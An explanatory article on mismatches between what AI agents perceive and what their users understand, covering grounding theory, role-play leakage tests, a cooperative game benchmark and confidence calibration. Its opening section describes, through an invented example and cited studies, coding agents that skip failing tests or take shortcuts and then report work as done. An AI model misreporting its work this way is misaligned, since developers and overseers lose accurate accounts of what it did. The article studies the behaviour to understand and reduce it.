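# When AI agents and people perceive the same exchange differently

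## What does it mean for an AI agent and a person to perceive the same exchange differently?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, choosing an action such as editing a file or searching the web, reading the result, and then choosing the next action. People interact with agents through a chat window, a loudspeaker, a robot's body or an animated face, and the two sides rarely receive the same information. The agent may have read forty files and a page of error messages while the person sees one line of it all, and the person may see a screen or hear a synthetic voice that is never part of the agent's input. One result is a *perception gap*, the difference between what a system had to convey, according to its own records or probabilities, and what the user understood.

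### One exchange, two views

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a date parser accept a new format and to check that the tests pass. The agent edits the parser and runs 42 tests, one of which fails. It tries two fixes, but neither works, so it marks the failing test to be skipped and reruns the suite. Then it tells the developer, "Done. The parser accepts the new format and the test suite runs cleanly."

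| Moment | The agent's context | The developer's screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First test run | 41 passed, 1 failed, with the full error output | A collapsed line: a command ran |
| Two repairs | Both edits and both new failures | "Edited 2 files" |
| Workaround | The edit that skips the failing test | One more name in a list of changed files |
| Last test run | 41 passed, 1 skipped | A collapsed line: a command ran |
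| Final message | "Done", after everything above | "Done" |
| Outside the chat | Nothing | The running application, and a release due at four o'clock |

The developer concludes that all 42 tests pass. The log and that conclusion differ by one test, and this is the perception gap.

Everything in the middle column is in the agent's context window, the text a model can take in at one time. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, explains that a single turn may involve hundreds of tool calls and that the prompt for each new turn includes the earlier messages and tool calls. The developer doesn't have this view. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a "reciprocal asymmetry" in which users can only infer an agent's uncertainty, tool failures and unresolved tasks from logs, messages and outcomes, and the agent can only infer the user's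 condition from what the user types or does.

The exchange above is invented, but similar ones have occurred. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent's reports did not convey an earlier failure in pytest, a testing tool. A language model that read only those reports failed a question about the episode three times out of three, while a model with the full record answered it correctly each time.

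It is harder to say how often this happens. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of agents that keep extending their own code, the agents reported completion and named no failing check in 52% of the steps they failed. But they typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, so many may have had no failure in context to report. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) comes closer to the invented case. It uses small repositories that each contain a shortcut that makes the work look finished. Most of the fourteen agent configurations never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done.

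### Three differences that can come apart

An *access difference* exists when one party receives information that the other does not. The error output and the four o'clock release are both examples. An *interpretation difference* exists when both parties receive the same signal but take it to mean different things. The word "Done" is an example. In the agent's context, it follows a run without failures, but the developer takes it to mean that the code satisfies every test. A *perspective error* is a party's mistake about what the other perceives, knows or has understood. The developer makes one by assuming that the agent saw only passing tests.

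The invented exchange contains all three, but they can occur separately. If the agent had written "one test still fails and I have set it to skip", both parties would know that a test was failing and being skipped. The access difference would remain, since the developer still would not have read the error output. A perspective error would occur on its own if the developer had the failing test open in a terminal and read it exactly as the agent did, but the agent, with no sign of this, explained the failure from scratch. The only harm would be that the developer read an explanation they didn't need.

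*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines a real session that comes close to a pure difference in interpretation. An agent ran a code checker and kept one line of its output: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." The line can mean that nothing needed fixing or only that the tool changed nothing, and a developer who saw it could have read it either way. A later check found a formatting error.

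There are also counts, from conversations between people. In the Map Task, a set of 128 recorded dialogues published in 1991, one participant (the giver) describes a route on a printed map and another (the follower) draws it on a second map that differs in places. Neither sees the other's map. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, use these dialogues to separate two conditions. In "perceptual asymmetry" the participants observe different evidence, and in "propositional asymmetry" they share a scene and draw different conclusions from it. The terms correspond closely to access difference and interpretation difference. They sorted 13,077 mentions of landmarks by how the landmark appears on the two maps:

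| Landmark on the two maps | Mentions | Misunderstandings | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same on both | 8,330 | 18 | 0.2% |
| On both, under different names | 914 | 13 | 1.4% |
| On one map only | 2,877 | 93 | 3.2% |
| Twice on one map, once on the other | 956 | 115 | 12.0% |

A landmark that appears on only one map is an access difference, and it seldom led to a misunderstanding. In most of those mentions (1,811), the pair had not yet settled what the landmark referred to. In the 18 cases in the top row, the two people had different things in mind even though the landmark was on both maps under the same name.

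The bottom row is the one that resembles "Done". *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) illustrates it with a parked van that appears twice on the giver's map and once on the follower's. The giver says "the parked van" and means the upper one. The follower finds the lower one and carries on. Followers notice a missing landmark as soon as they look for it, but with a duplicate they find a plausible match and have no reason to ask. The figures call for some caution because the labels come from GPT-5, a language model that could see both maps. Zhu and colleagues relay a warning that such an annotator may underestimate what the participants did not know about each other.

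### Why conversation usually works

People avoid most of this trouble through *grounding*, which Clark and Brennan (1991) describe in *Grounding in Communication*. Grounding means establishing that something said has been understood, which adds it to the *common ground*, the information that the parties to a conversation mutually take for granted. On their account, a speaker contributes to a conversation only when the partner accepts the utterance by giving evidence of understanding it. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Alan has not succeeded in asking his question until she gives that answer.

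How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. They aim for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which is stricter for a telephone number than for gossip. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. Listeners commonly give this evidence by acknowledging what was said ("uh huh", a nod), by responding in a way that fits, such as answering a question, or by continuing to pay attention.

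Conversation relies on each party having a fair idea of what the other can perceive. A speaker who points at a flower assumes that the listener can see it. If the listener has turned away, the speaker stops and starts again. In-Mind's *How on Earth Do People Understand Each Other in Everyday Conversation?* describes the usual rule of thumb, physical copresence, by which people who are together and attending to the same thing treat it as shared. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, note that speakers assume their audience shares their presuppositions. They add that in real conversations presuppositions do vary between participants, "though usually not too drastically".

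A developer and an agent perceive the same exchange very differently, and the medium does little to expose the difference. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may offer, among them copresence, visibility, audibility and the chance to review a message. Face-to-face talk has six of them. Email has two, because the reader can look back at a message and the writer can revise it before sending. An agent's *work report*, the message telling its user what it did and what resulted, has much the same properties as an email.

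Now suppose the developer answers "Great, merge it." By Clark and Brennan's account, this is a fitting next turn and so counts as good evidence that the developer understood. Yet the developer would have written the same words if every test had passed. The exchange looks like successful grounding but has added a falsehood to the common ground. *Repair*, the steps by which people notice and correct a misunderstanding, does not begin because neither side has a cue to start it.

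Some recent work argues that theories of collaboration between people and agents start from the wrong assumptions. *Channelling, Coordinating, Collaborating* (2026), which concerns people with differing abilities, objects that current frameworks presume everyone can perceive the same evidence. It argues that when access is unequal, so is the effort needed to establish common ground. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) doubts that mutual knowledge is a sensible aim between people and language models, and looks for grounding in successfully coordinated action instead. Coordinated action is easier to observe, but by that standard the developer and the agent would count as well grounded until the skipped test mattered to someone.

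### Mismatched perception and mental models

Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman (2019), in *People and AI See Things Differently*, made a broader version of the argument before coding agents of this kind were in use. They start from the common safeguard of having a person check the machine's decisions, which often fails because the person misses an error, sees one where there is none, or has no time to act. A fundamental cause, in their view, is that people and machines perceive and reason about the world differently. For example, Amazon's Alexa speakers began to laugh because they were picking up the command "Alexa, laugh" in rooms that seemed quiet to their owners.

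Such mismatches lead people to form wrong *mental models*, or ideas of what a system can do, and so to mispredict its failures. In the central example, the occupants of a semi-autonomous car see a fire engine stopped in the road and assume that the car has detected it too. Many such cars at the time tracked moving objects and ignored stationary ones. An occupant who knew this might have taken the wheel. People can also trust a system too little, as when pilots doubt one that has far more sensor data than they do.

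Amershi and colleagues propose two design principles:

- **Build on shared perception.** However a system finds a tumour, it can mark the place on a slide that the doctor can also inspect. A car that relies on laser ranging can highlight the objects it has detected on a display.
- **Make outputs easy to verify.** Where differences in perception lead to different conclusions, a person should be able to check the system's answer. This takes evidence and time, a reasonable level of trust, and behaviour that does not shift unexpectedly when developers retrain the model. For some judgments, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, there is nothing to check against at the moment of decision.

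It is a short position paper with no experiment of its own. Its largest number, a reduction of up to 85% in human error when diagnosing metastatic breast cancer, comes from a simulated partnership and depends on the assumption that the team can accurately tell whose answer to follow, which is most of the difficulty.

Still, the principles also apply to the developer's case. Following the first would mean showing the skipped test where the developer looks, and following the second would mean attaching the test output to the claim that the suite runs cleanly. Both mainly address differences in access. They would have helped less with "No fixes applied", because both parties could read that text.

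### What "the system believes" can mean

To compare how an AI agent and a person perceive the same exchange, we need a testable definition of what it means for the agent to perceive it. None of the candidate definitions requires a view on machine consciousness.

The most solid evidence of what information a system had to convey is the record of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes the plan an agent states, the report it writes afterwards, and the *execution log*, which is kept by the surrounding software rather than written by the agent. If the log contains a failed test, the system had a failed test to convey. Another possible source is *model confidence*, the probability that a model assigns to its answer being right. Li and colleagues measured it by restricting models to answering yes or no and reading off the probability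 of the chosen word. The last source is an agent's answers to direct questions. Xu and colleagues made isolated copies of agents partway through their work and asked the copies what had happened so far. The copies answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, so the agents had the information to give, even if their routine reports left it out.

"The system believes it *conveyed* this" is a further claim, about the user's state of mind, and direct questions can test it too. One can ask a copy of the agent whether the developer knows about the skipped test, then ask the developer. If the copy answers yes and the developer has never heard of it, the agent has made a perspective error.

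These measures can give different results. In another session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request that the user cared about tracked a branch in a contributor's copy of the repository. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. Measured against the log, there was a gap between what had happened and what "Done" led the user to expect. But the agent found the mistake only after investigating, so a copy of the agent questioned at the time would presumably have said that the pull request was up to date. On that measure there was no gap, because the agent had accurately conveyed its own mistaken belief. A study of perception gaps therefore has to state which measure it uses, because an agent that passes on its own error needs a different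 remedy from one that leaves out something it had on record.

### The objection that only one side is communicating

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, would reject much of this vocabulary. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, he argues that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others may challenge and the speaker must answer for. In exchanges with language models, he says, only people do this. They decide whether an output is correct and bear the consequences of acting on it, and an output has no standing unless someone takes it up. On this view, writing that an agent believed or meant something is a category mistake, because it projects a feature of human practice onto a machine. Greater capability would not change this, because the criterion is "not behavioral but positional". An agent would need a place in a practice of mutual accountability, which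 it cannot gain by performing well on tests.

If that is right, there is nobody on the machine's side to be misunderstood. But the perception gap remains, even given what Fenoglio concedes. He grants that a system may model its own operation and produce reliable self-reports without undertaking any commitment, and the method of direct questions needs only reliable self-reports. He also grants that the "engineering phenomena" remain when we drop the language of intention, just as metal fatigue is real even though aircraft don't want anything. One such phenomenon is the mismatch between a log that records a failed test and a developer who, when asked, says every test passed. We can measure that mismatch without deciding whether the agent asserted anything.

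The objection has more force when it comes to blame. If only people can hold commitments, then those who built, deployed or relied on the agent are responsible for a misleading "Done", and calling the message a lie requires an argument beyond the measurement. Fenoglio's emphasis on the receiver also gives a practical reason to question users directly. If an output's standing depends on how people interpret it, we can't tell from the agent's text alone what the developer now believes.

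## Do language models keep track of what others can see and know?

To write a useful message, a writer has to keep track of what the reader has and hasn't perceived, and word the message accordingly. An agent that writes "Done" to a developer who never saw the test output has failed at one or both of these tasks. People often fail at them too, and psychologists have measured how badly.

### How well people manage it

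For her doctorate at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday to You", while someone else tried to name it. The tappers expected their listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners recognised only about 3%. Tappers hear the melody and the words in their heads as they tap. They know that the listener hears only knocking, but they can't judge how little the knocking conveys by itself. This is an example of the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when reasoning about someone who knows less.

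A related bias, the *illusion of transparency*, is people's tendency to overestimate how well others can discern their internal states, such as feelings and intentions. Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998) reported three sets of studies of this bias in *The Illusion of Transparency*. Liars, for example, thought their lies were easier to detect than they were. Gilovich and his colleagues proposed that people start from their own vivid experience and adjust too little for the fact that nobody else shares it.

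Van Boven, Medvec and Gilovich (2003), in *The Illusion of Transparency in Negotiations*, found that negotiators who were hiding their preferences overestimated how much they had revealed. Experienced negotiators who were trying to convey some of their preferences also overestimated how well their partners could discern them. The second situation is closer to that of an agent reporting on its work, because the agent is supposed to be understood.

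Written text makes this worse. In 2005 Justin Kruger and colleagues had students send each other serious or sarcastic statements by email or voice recording. The senders expected their partners to identify the tone about 78% of the time in either medium. Partners identified it 73% of the time from the recordings but only 56% from the emails, when guessing would have given 50%. The senders could "hear" their own sarcasm in the email, much as the tappers could hear the tune.

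Listeners have a similar problem. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) tracked people's eye movements as they followed instructions to move objects around a set of cubbyholes. Some of the objects were visible only to the listener. In one arrangement, both people could see two candles of different sizes, and the listener could also see a third, smaller one. When the speaker asked for "the small candle", they could only have meant the smaller of the two shared candles. Listeners tended to look first at the candle the speaker couldn't see, and some reached for it. Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners also consider objects only they know about, and use mutual knowledge afterwards to correct themselves. Much of the later research finds instead that listeners take the speaker's perspective into account from early on, as one cue among several.

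The tappers knew that the listener couldn't hear the tune, and the people who looked at the smallest candle could have said that the speaker couldn't see it. Both groups had the relevant knowledge, but it influenced their behaviour too little or too late. Much of the research on language models tests whether the models fail in the same way.

### Speaking for a character who knows less

Software for games and simulations often keeps a single record of a scene, including who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character knows. It passes this record to a language model that writes one character's lines, so the model has information that the character lacks. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether that information stays out of the character's replies.

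In one of the 480 scenes, the model plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in a coastal town. The record includes a remark by Alex, "The glove is in the church", and marks it as inaudible to Mira. A companion asks Mira what she knows about the item and its location. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, replied, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church".

A model could also name a church by luck. To measure guessing, Zhang gave each scene a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. The score for each reply, called *net use*, is

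D = I(target) − I(foil)

where I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own scene and 0 if it names neither, and I(foil) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from the twin scene and 0 if it names neither. The average of D over many scenes, in percentage points, is the reported leak rate. The table works this out for three ways in which a model might answer.

| How the model answers | Glove-and-church scene | Broom-and-stairwell scene | Average |
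| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats the hidden fact each time | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 (100 points) |
| Guesses "the church" each time | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Says that Mira heard nothing | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Guesses cancel out because they do not change when the hidden fact changes. Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer for the twin scene, replying that the broom was in the stairwell, so it scored 100 points on this pair.

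Across 11 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), net use averaged 66.7 points for speech in a language the character doesn't know and 72.2 points for speech the character can't hear. Every model was above 45 points in both conditions. When the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, and not about the content, net use was still 52.7 points.

In separate calls, Zhang asked the same models, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Leaks were no rarer in the scenes where the models answered correctly, with net use at 68.4 points, which suggests that the leaks weren't caused by ignorance of what the character could understand. Sometimes a character even denies understanding the speech and then reveals part of it in the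 same reply, as in "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

A few models did misread what the character could hear or understand. In all 288 scenes, GLM-4.7-Flash answered that the character understood the foreign speech. For inaudible speech, Phi-4 gave the right answer only 34% of the time and Nemotron-3-Nano only 54%, so part of their leakage came from misreading.

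A second set of scenes added actions the character couldn't see (60.6 points) and private messages the character couldn't read (72.0 points). The hidden facts also affected what characters did. When characters played by four of the models had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact from the first place to the second raised the rate at which they chose the second by 49 to 63 points.

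### Stronger models and fragile compliance

Most proprietary models did far better. The first two columns below come from the original scenes, with the companion asking directly what was said. The last column comes from a different experiment on inaudible speech. That experiment started from a sparser prompt, then simultaneously changed the general instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene record and the wording of the question.

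| Model | Unknown language | Inaudible speech | Inaudible speech, before and after the change of format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 → 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 → 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (large, open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 → 67.2 |

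Evasiveness alone does not explain the low scores, because all six proprietary models passed on the content of speech in about 99% of replies or more when the character could hear and understand it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the only one of the six without a low score on foreign speech, but its rate fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points with high instead of low reasoning effort. Extra reasoning helped most open-weight models much less. Their average for foreign speech did not change, and the modest fall for inaudible speech came almost entirely from one model.

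Results also depended on details that should not matter. Gemma-4-31B never leaked inaudible speech in the sparser prompt, but its leak rate reached 62 points when only the layout of the scene record changed. The description of the character raised Qwen3.8-27B's rate from 9 to 68 points. In each case the prompt still said that the character couldn't hear the speech. A low rate in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model won't leak inaudible speech in another, although four of the proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point throughout.

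The most reliable remedy was to withhold from the model whatever its character couldn't perceive. Zhang replaced each hidden event with the part the character could still observe, so that a hidden action became "Alex appears to put something away". Across the open-weight models, this cut average net use in the second set of scenes from 60.7 points to zero, with almost no effect on what characters said about events they had perceived. Deleting the events also stopped the leaks, but characters often failed to mention the part they could have observed. Both methods need an accurate record of who perceived what, and most software other than game engines doesn't have one.

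### Speaking to others who know less

An agent has to speak to a user who knows less than it does, which is different from speaking as such a person in role-play. Li, An and Du (2026), in *SANZARU*, tested something closer to the agent's situation by adapting *BOMBANANA!*, a video game in which three players cooperate to defuse a bomb. Each team in the test is made up of three copies of the same language model, which talk to each other and never to a person.

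The agent called Deaf sees the bomb but hears nothing. Mute holds the manual but communicates only by gesture, using 42 hand symbols that have no agreed meaning. Blind can cut the wires but can't see their colours or anyone's gestures. For the team to succeed, Deaf usually has to describe the bomb aloud to Mute, who looks up the right wire and signs it back. Deaf then tells Blind which wire to cut. Every agent's instructions state what each of the three can and cannot perceive.

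Seven models played 1,512 games and won 49% of them. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, won 86%, and the worst, Qwen-3.8-Flash, won 20%. These figures reflect settings as well as ability, since three of the models, including Qwen-3.8-Flash, ran with extended reasoning switched off to save money. Qwen-3.8-Flash won 60% when allowed to reason without a limit.

Li, An and Du gave a single copy of GPT-5.6-Luna all the views, the manual and the wire cutters to see how much of the difficulty came from dividing the task. It defused 90% of the bombs, while a team of three copies defused 41%. Misjudging teammates accounts for only part of that gap. A team also has to invent a code, and relaying each message can take a round, during which the bomb may change. In the standard puzzles with a flashing light, where timing matters most, the single agent won every game and the team won 28%.

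The transcripts of the 771 lost games give more direct evidence. Li, An and Du checked them for five kinds of mistakes about a teammate, all of them perspective errors in the sense used here.

| What the agent did | What it wrongly assumed about the teammate | Share of lost games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acted on a guessed meaning of a symbol, or passed the guess on as fact | The teammate meant what the agent guessed | 74% |
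| Relied on an ability the teammate lacks, for example by naming a colour to Blind | The teammate can perceive or do this | 67% |
| Sent a needed fact to one teammate but not to the one who needed it | The teammate already has the fact | 54% |
| Worked out an answer for the bomb's present state, when the cut would come later | The teammate will face what the agent sees now | 28% |
| Spoke to Deaf or gestured to Blind | The teammate can receive the message | 19% |

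All but 18 of the lost games contained at least one of these five mistakes. This doesn't show that the mistakes caused the losses, because four of the five were counted only in lost games. The fifth, sending a message on a channel the teammate can't receive, was recorded automatically in every game and occurred in 11% of wins and 19% of losses. The counts for the other four also depend on the judgement of a language model, Claude Opus 5, which read each transcript three times. A person reviewed most of the cases where those readings disagreed, but none of the other cases.

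Hints did not help the teams win more games. The mildest of three sets told the agents to "stand where the receiver stands" before sending anything, and the most explicit listed every route a message could take and prescribed an opening move. GPT-5.6-Luna's teams won 40.7% of games with no hints, 40.7% with the mild set, 30.1% with the intermediate set and 20.8% with the most explicit. With the most explicit hints, wrong cuts fell from 62 to 37, but games that ran out of time rose from 66 to 134. These results come from one model, and as Li, An and Du acknowledge, the hints may have been poor, or following a prescribed procedure may have burdened the teams more than working one out.

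Some teams did use what they knew about their teammates well. Blind can't see gestures but receives one blank for each symbol, so a Mute agent in a Gemini-3.8-Flash team sent Blind two symbols to indicate wire two. In another game, Mute signed the manual's answer in Morse code without any prior agreement, and Deaf decoded it. Both agents were copies of GPT-5.6-Terra, which may explain why one understood a code the other had thought of. A person might well have seen only a string of hand symbols. Identical models may understand each other more easily than a person understands a model, so the win rates are not reliable estimates of how often an agent and its user would succeed.

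### Judging a good answer and producing one

The gap between stating a boundary and keeping it resembles a more general gap between judging language and producing it. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared up to 14 models in two roles, using the same underlying items for both. As "speakers" the models had to produce an appropriate answer, and as "listeners" they had to judge whether a given answer was appropriate.

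One task used questions that contain a false assumption, such as "How old is the current king of France?" A good answer points out that France has no king. On one set of German political questions of this kind, Mistral-7B rejected the false assumption in only 2% of its own answers, yet as a judge it agreed with human annotators on more than 30% of answers. Another task was to choose between words such as "the" and "a" where the context makes only one appropriate. Qwen-3-14B was 56 points more accurate when judging these choices than when making them.

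The pattern weakens or reverses in stronger models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges. On the political questions, GPT-4o tended to succeed or fail in both roles on the same items. In one of the two sets, it produced a good answer to 97% of the items it had judged correctly and 3% of those it had judged wrongly. LLaMA-8B showed the opposite relation, producing a good answer to 6% of the items it had judged correctly and 22% of those it had judged wrongly.

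None of these tasks is about what another party can see or has been told, so Sieker and Zarrieß's results are not direct evidence about perspective errors. They do bear on how to interpret such evidence, because a model may answer correctly when asked what someone perceives but not write accordingly, or write accordingly but answer incorrectly.

### Not knowing, or knowing without using

A model that writes something unsuited to its audience may lack a correct representation of what the audience perceives, or it may have one that doesn't affect what it writes. Telling the model what the audience perceives can fix the first problem, but the second needs a different remedy, such as a filter on the model's input or a check on its output.

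For simple facts stated in the prompt, the evidence favours the explanation that models know the facts but don't use them. In the role-play scenes, most models identified the boundary when asked, but they leaked just as much in the scenes where they identified it correctly. Zhang cites a similar result from SimpleToM, a test based on short stories, in which models correctly say what a character knows but then mispredict what the character will do. In the bomb game, agents spoke to Deaf even though their instructions said that Deaf hears nothing. This supports the explanation less directly, because the game did not include separate questions about what each agent knew at that moment.

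The division is less clean than it looks, though, because whether a model "knows" something depends on how it is asked. Zhang had models list what the character could perceive and then answer from that list, which cut leaks by about 65% on average. Four models wrote accurate lists and then leaked almost nothing. But six of the 11 models wrongly listed inaudible speech as something the character had heard, with error rates of 39–93%. Nine of the 11 had mostly answered a yes-or-no question about the same thing correctly, so at least four models often made a mistake in their own lists that they mostly avoided when asked directly. A direct question may prompt a model to work out something it would not otherwise have represented.

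Another, less worrying explanation for the role-play results is that the models were doing a different task well. Novelists routinely translate foreign speech for the reader and report what a character failed to notice. When Zhang asked models to write the character's line as the author of the scene, they leaked 76 and 81 points, close to the 82 and 87 points they leaked in role-play on the same questions. If habits learned from fiction cause much of the leakage, it could be rarer in ordinary work. However, most of the leakage remained after adding an explicit rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand, which lowered the rates by about 20 points.

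Ignorance is a more likely explanation when an agent has to infer the other party's state of mind. The prompts in the bomb game didn't include how a teammate had interpreted a symbol or who had already received which facts, and mistakes about these were among the most common. An agent working for a person is mostly in this position. Its context contains the test output, but usually nothing to show that the user hasn't seen it.

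A developer also cannot copy the remedy that worked best in role-play, which was to remove the secret from the model's input. A game character is not supposed to mention the secret, but a coding agent needs the failed test in its context so that it can tell the user about it. The nearest equivalent would be to add a record of what the user has seen. The results, particularly those with open-weight models, give reason to test whether an agent would use that record.

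## Does the user's confidence in an answer match the model's own?

When a language model answers a question, it also assigns a probability to its answer. Users rarely see this model confidence, so they have to judge from the wording how far to rely on the answer, and the wording often gives them little information.

### How researchers read a model's confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When the reply to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, these probabilities show the model's confidence directly. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to "C", 0.25 to "A", 0.15 to "B" and 0.07 to "D", and spreads the remaining 0.13 over tokens that aren't valid answers. The four letters total 0.87, so the model's confidence in its answer, C, is 0.40 divided by 0.87, or about 0.46.

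Open-ended answers need another step, because one answer can take many forms ("JFK", "John Kennedy"), each with its own probability. A common method is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability it assigns to "true" as its confidence.

Users don't see a model's token probabilities, which commercial services usually withhold even from programmers, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* The user gets a sentence such as "The answer is C, because…", which a model can write just as fluently when it gives C a probability of 0.46 as when it gives 0.99. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the model assigns its answer a probability of 0.46 and the reader assigns it 0.95.

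### Two kinds of error

Confidence can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own measure. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate at which answers are right. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

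Here N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, conf(Bₘ) is the average confidence in that bin, and acc(Bₘ) is the share of answers in the bin that are right. A perfect score is 0.

Good calibration is not enough, though. Someone who knows that a model is right 60% of the time, and so gives every answer 0.6, has an ECE of zero but can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell them apart. Its measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one:

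AUC = (1 / (N₊ × N₋)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ I(Cᵢ > Cⱼ)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the confidences in correct answer i and incorrect answer j, and I is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

An invented set of five answers shows how the measures work.

| Answer | Correct? | Model's confidence | Reader's confidence |
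| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | No | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 5 | No | 0.15 | 0.75 |

With two bins divided at 0.5, the model's upper bin holds three answers with an average confidence of 0.80, and two are right. Its lower bin holds two answers with an average confidence of 0.30, and one is right. The model's ECE is therefore 3/5 × |0.80 − 0.67| + 2/5 × |0.30 − 0.50| = 0.16. The reader's confidence in all five answers falls in the upper bin and averages 0.85, but 0.60 of the answers are right, so the reader's ECE is 0.25. The AUC compares each correct answer with each incorrect one, which makes six pairs. The model's confidence is higher for the correct answer in five pairs (0.83), and the reader's is higher in three (0.50), which is no better than guessing.

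Steyvers and colleagues define two gaps. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the reader's calibration error and the model's, here 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between their AUCs, here 0.83 − 0.50 = 0.33. Both gaps compare the reader and the model with the truth, not with each other. If a model is too cautious and its reader too trusting by the same amount, the calibration gap is zero even though their confidence differs on every answer.

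### What readers made of ordinary explanations

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues measured both gaps in experiments with 301 people in the United States. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects such as physics and history. GPT-4o mini gave short answers to 336 trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old, so the figures for the models are out of date, but the way people read the explanations may have changed less.

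Each participant saw 40 questions, each with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models wrote by default. The other 179 read explanations that the researchers had prompted the models to write with varying certainty and length. The last row for each measure below uses only this second group's ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

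| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE: readers, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: readers, default wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default wording, the calibration gap was 0.160 for GPT-3.5, 0.137 for PaLM 2 and 0.024 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini's gap was small partly because the model and its readers erred in different directions. The model's probabilities tended to be too low, while readers were still quite overconfident. On a separate measure that counts only overconfidence, the model scored 0.008 and its readers 0.084.

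The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers of the explanations did only slightly better than chance. This discrimination gap was similar for all three models, at 0.162, 0.144 and 0.188.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates the calibration gap. The researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, to cover the whole range of confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger set of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the discrimination gap, because a general expectation about accuracy doesn't help a reader tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

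Participants also estimated whether the answer was right, which is slightly different from estimating the model's confidence. A trivia enthusiast might rate an answer at 0.95 from personal knowledge, regardless of the explanation. On the multiple-choice questions, most participants had little such knowledge. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

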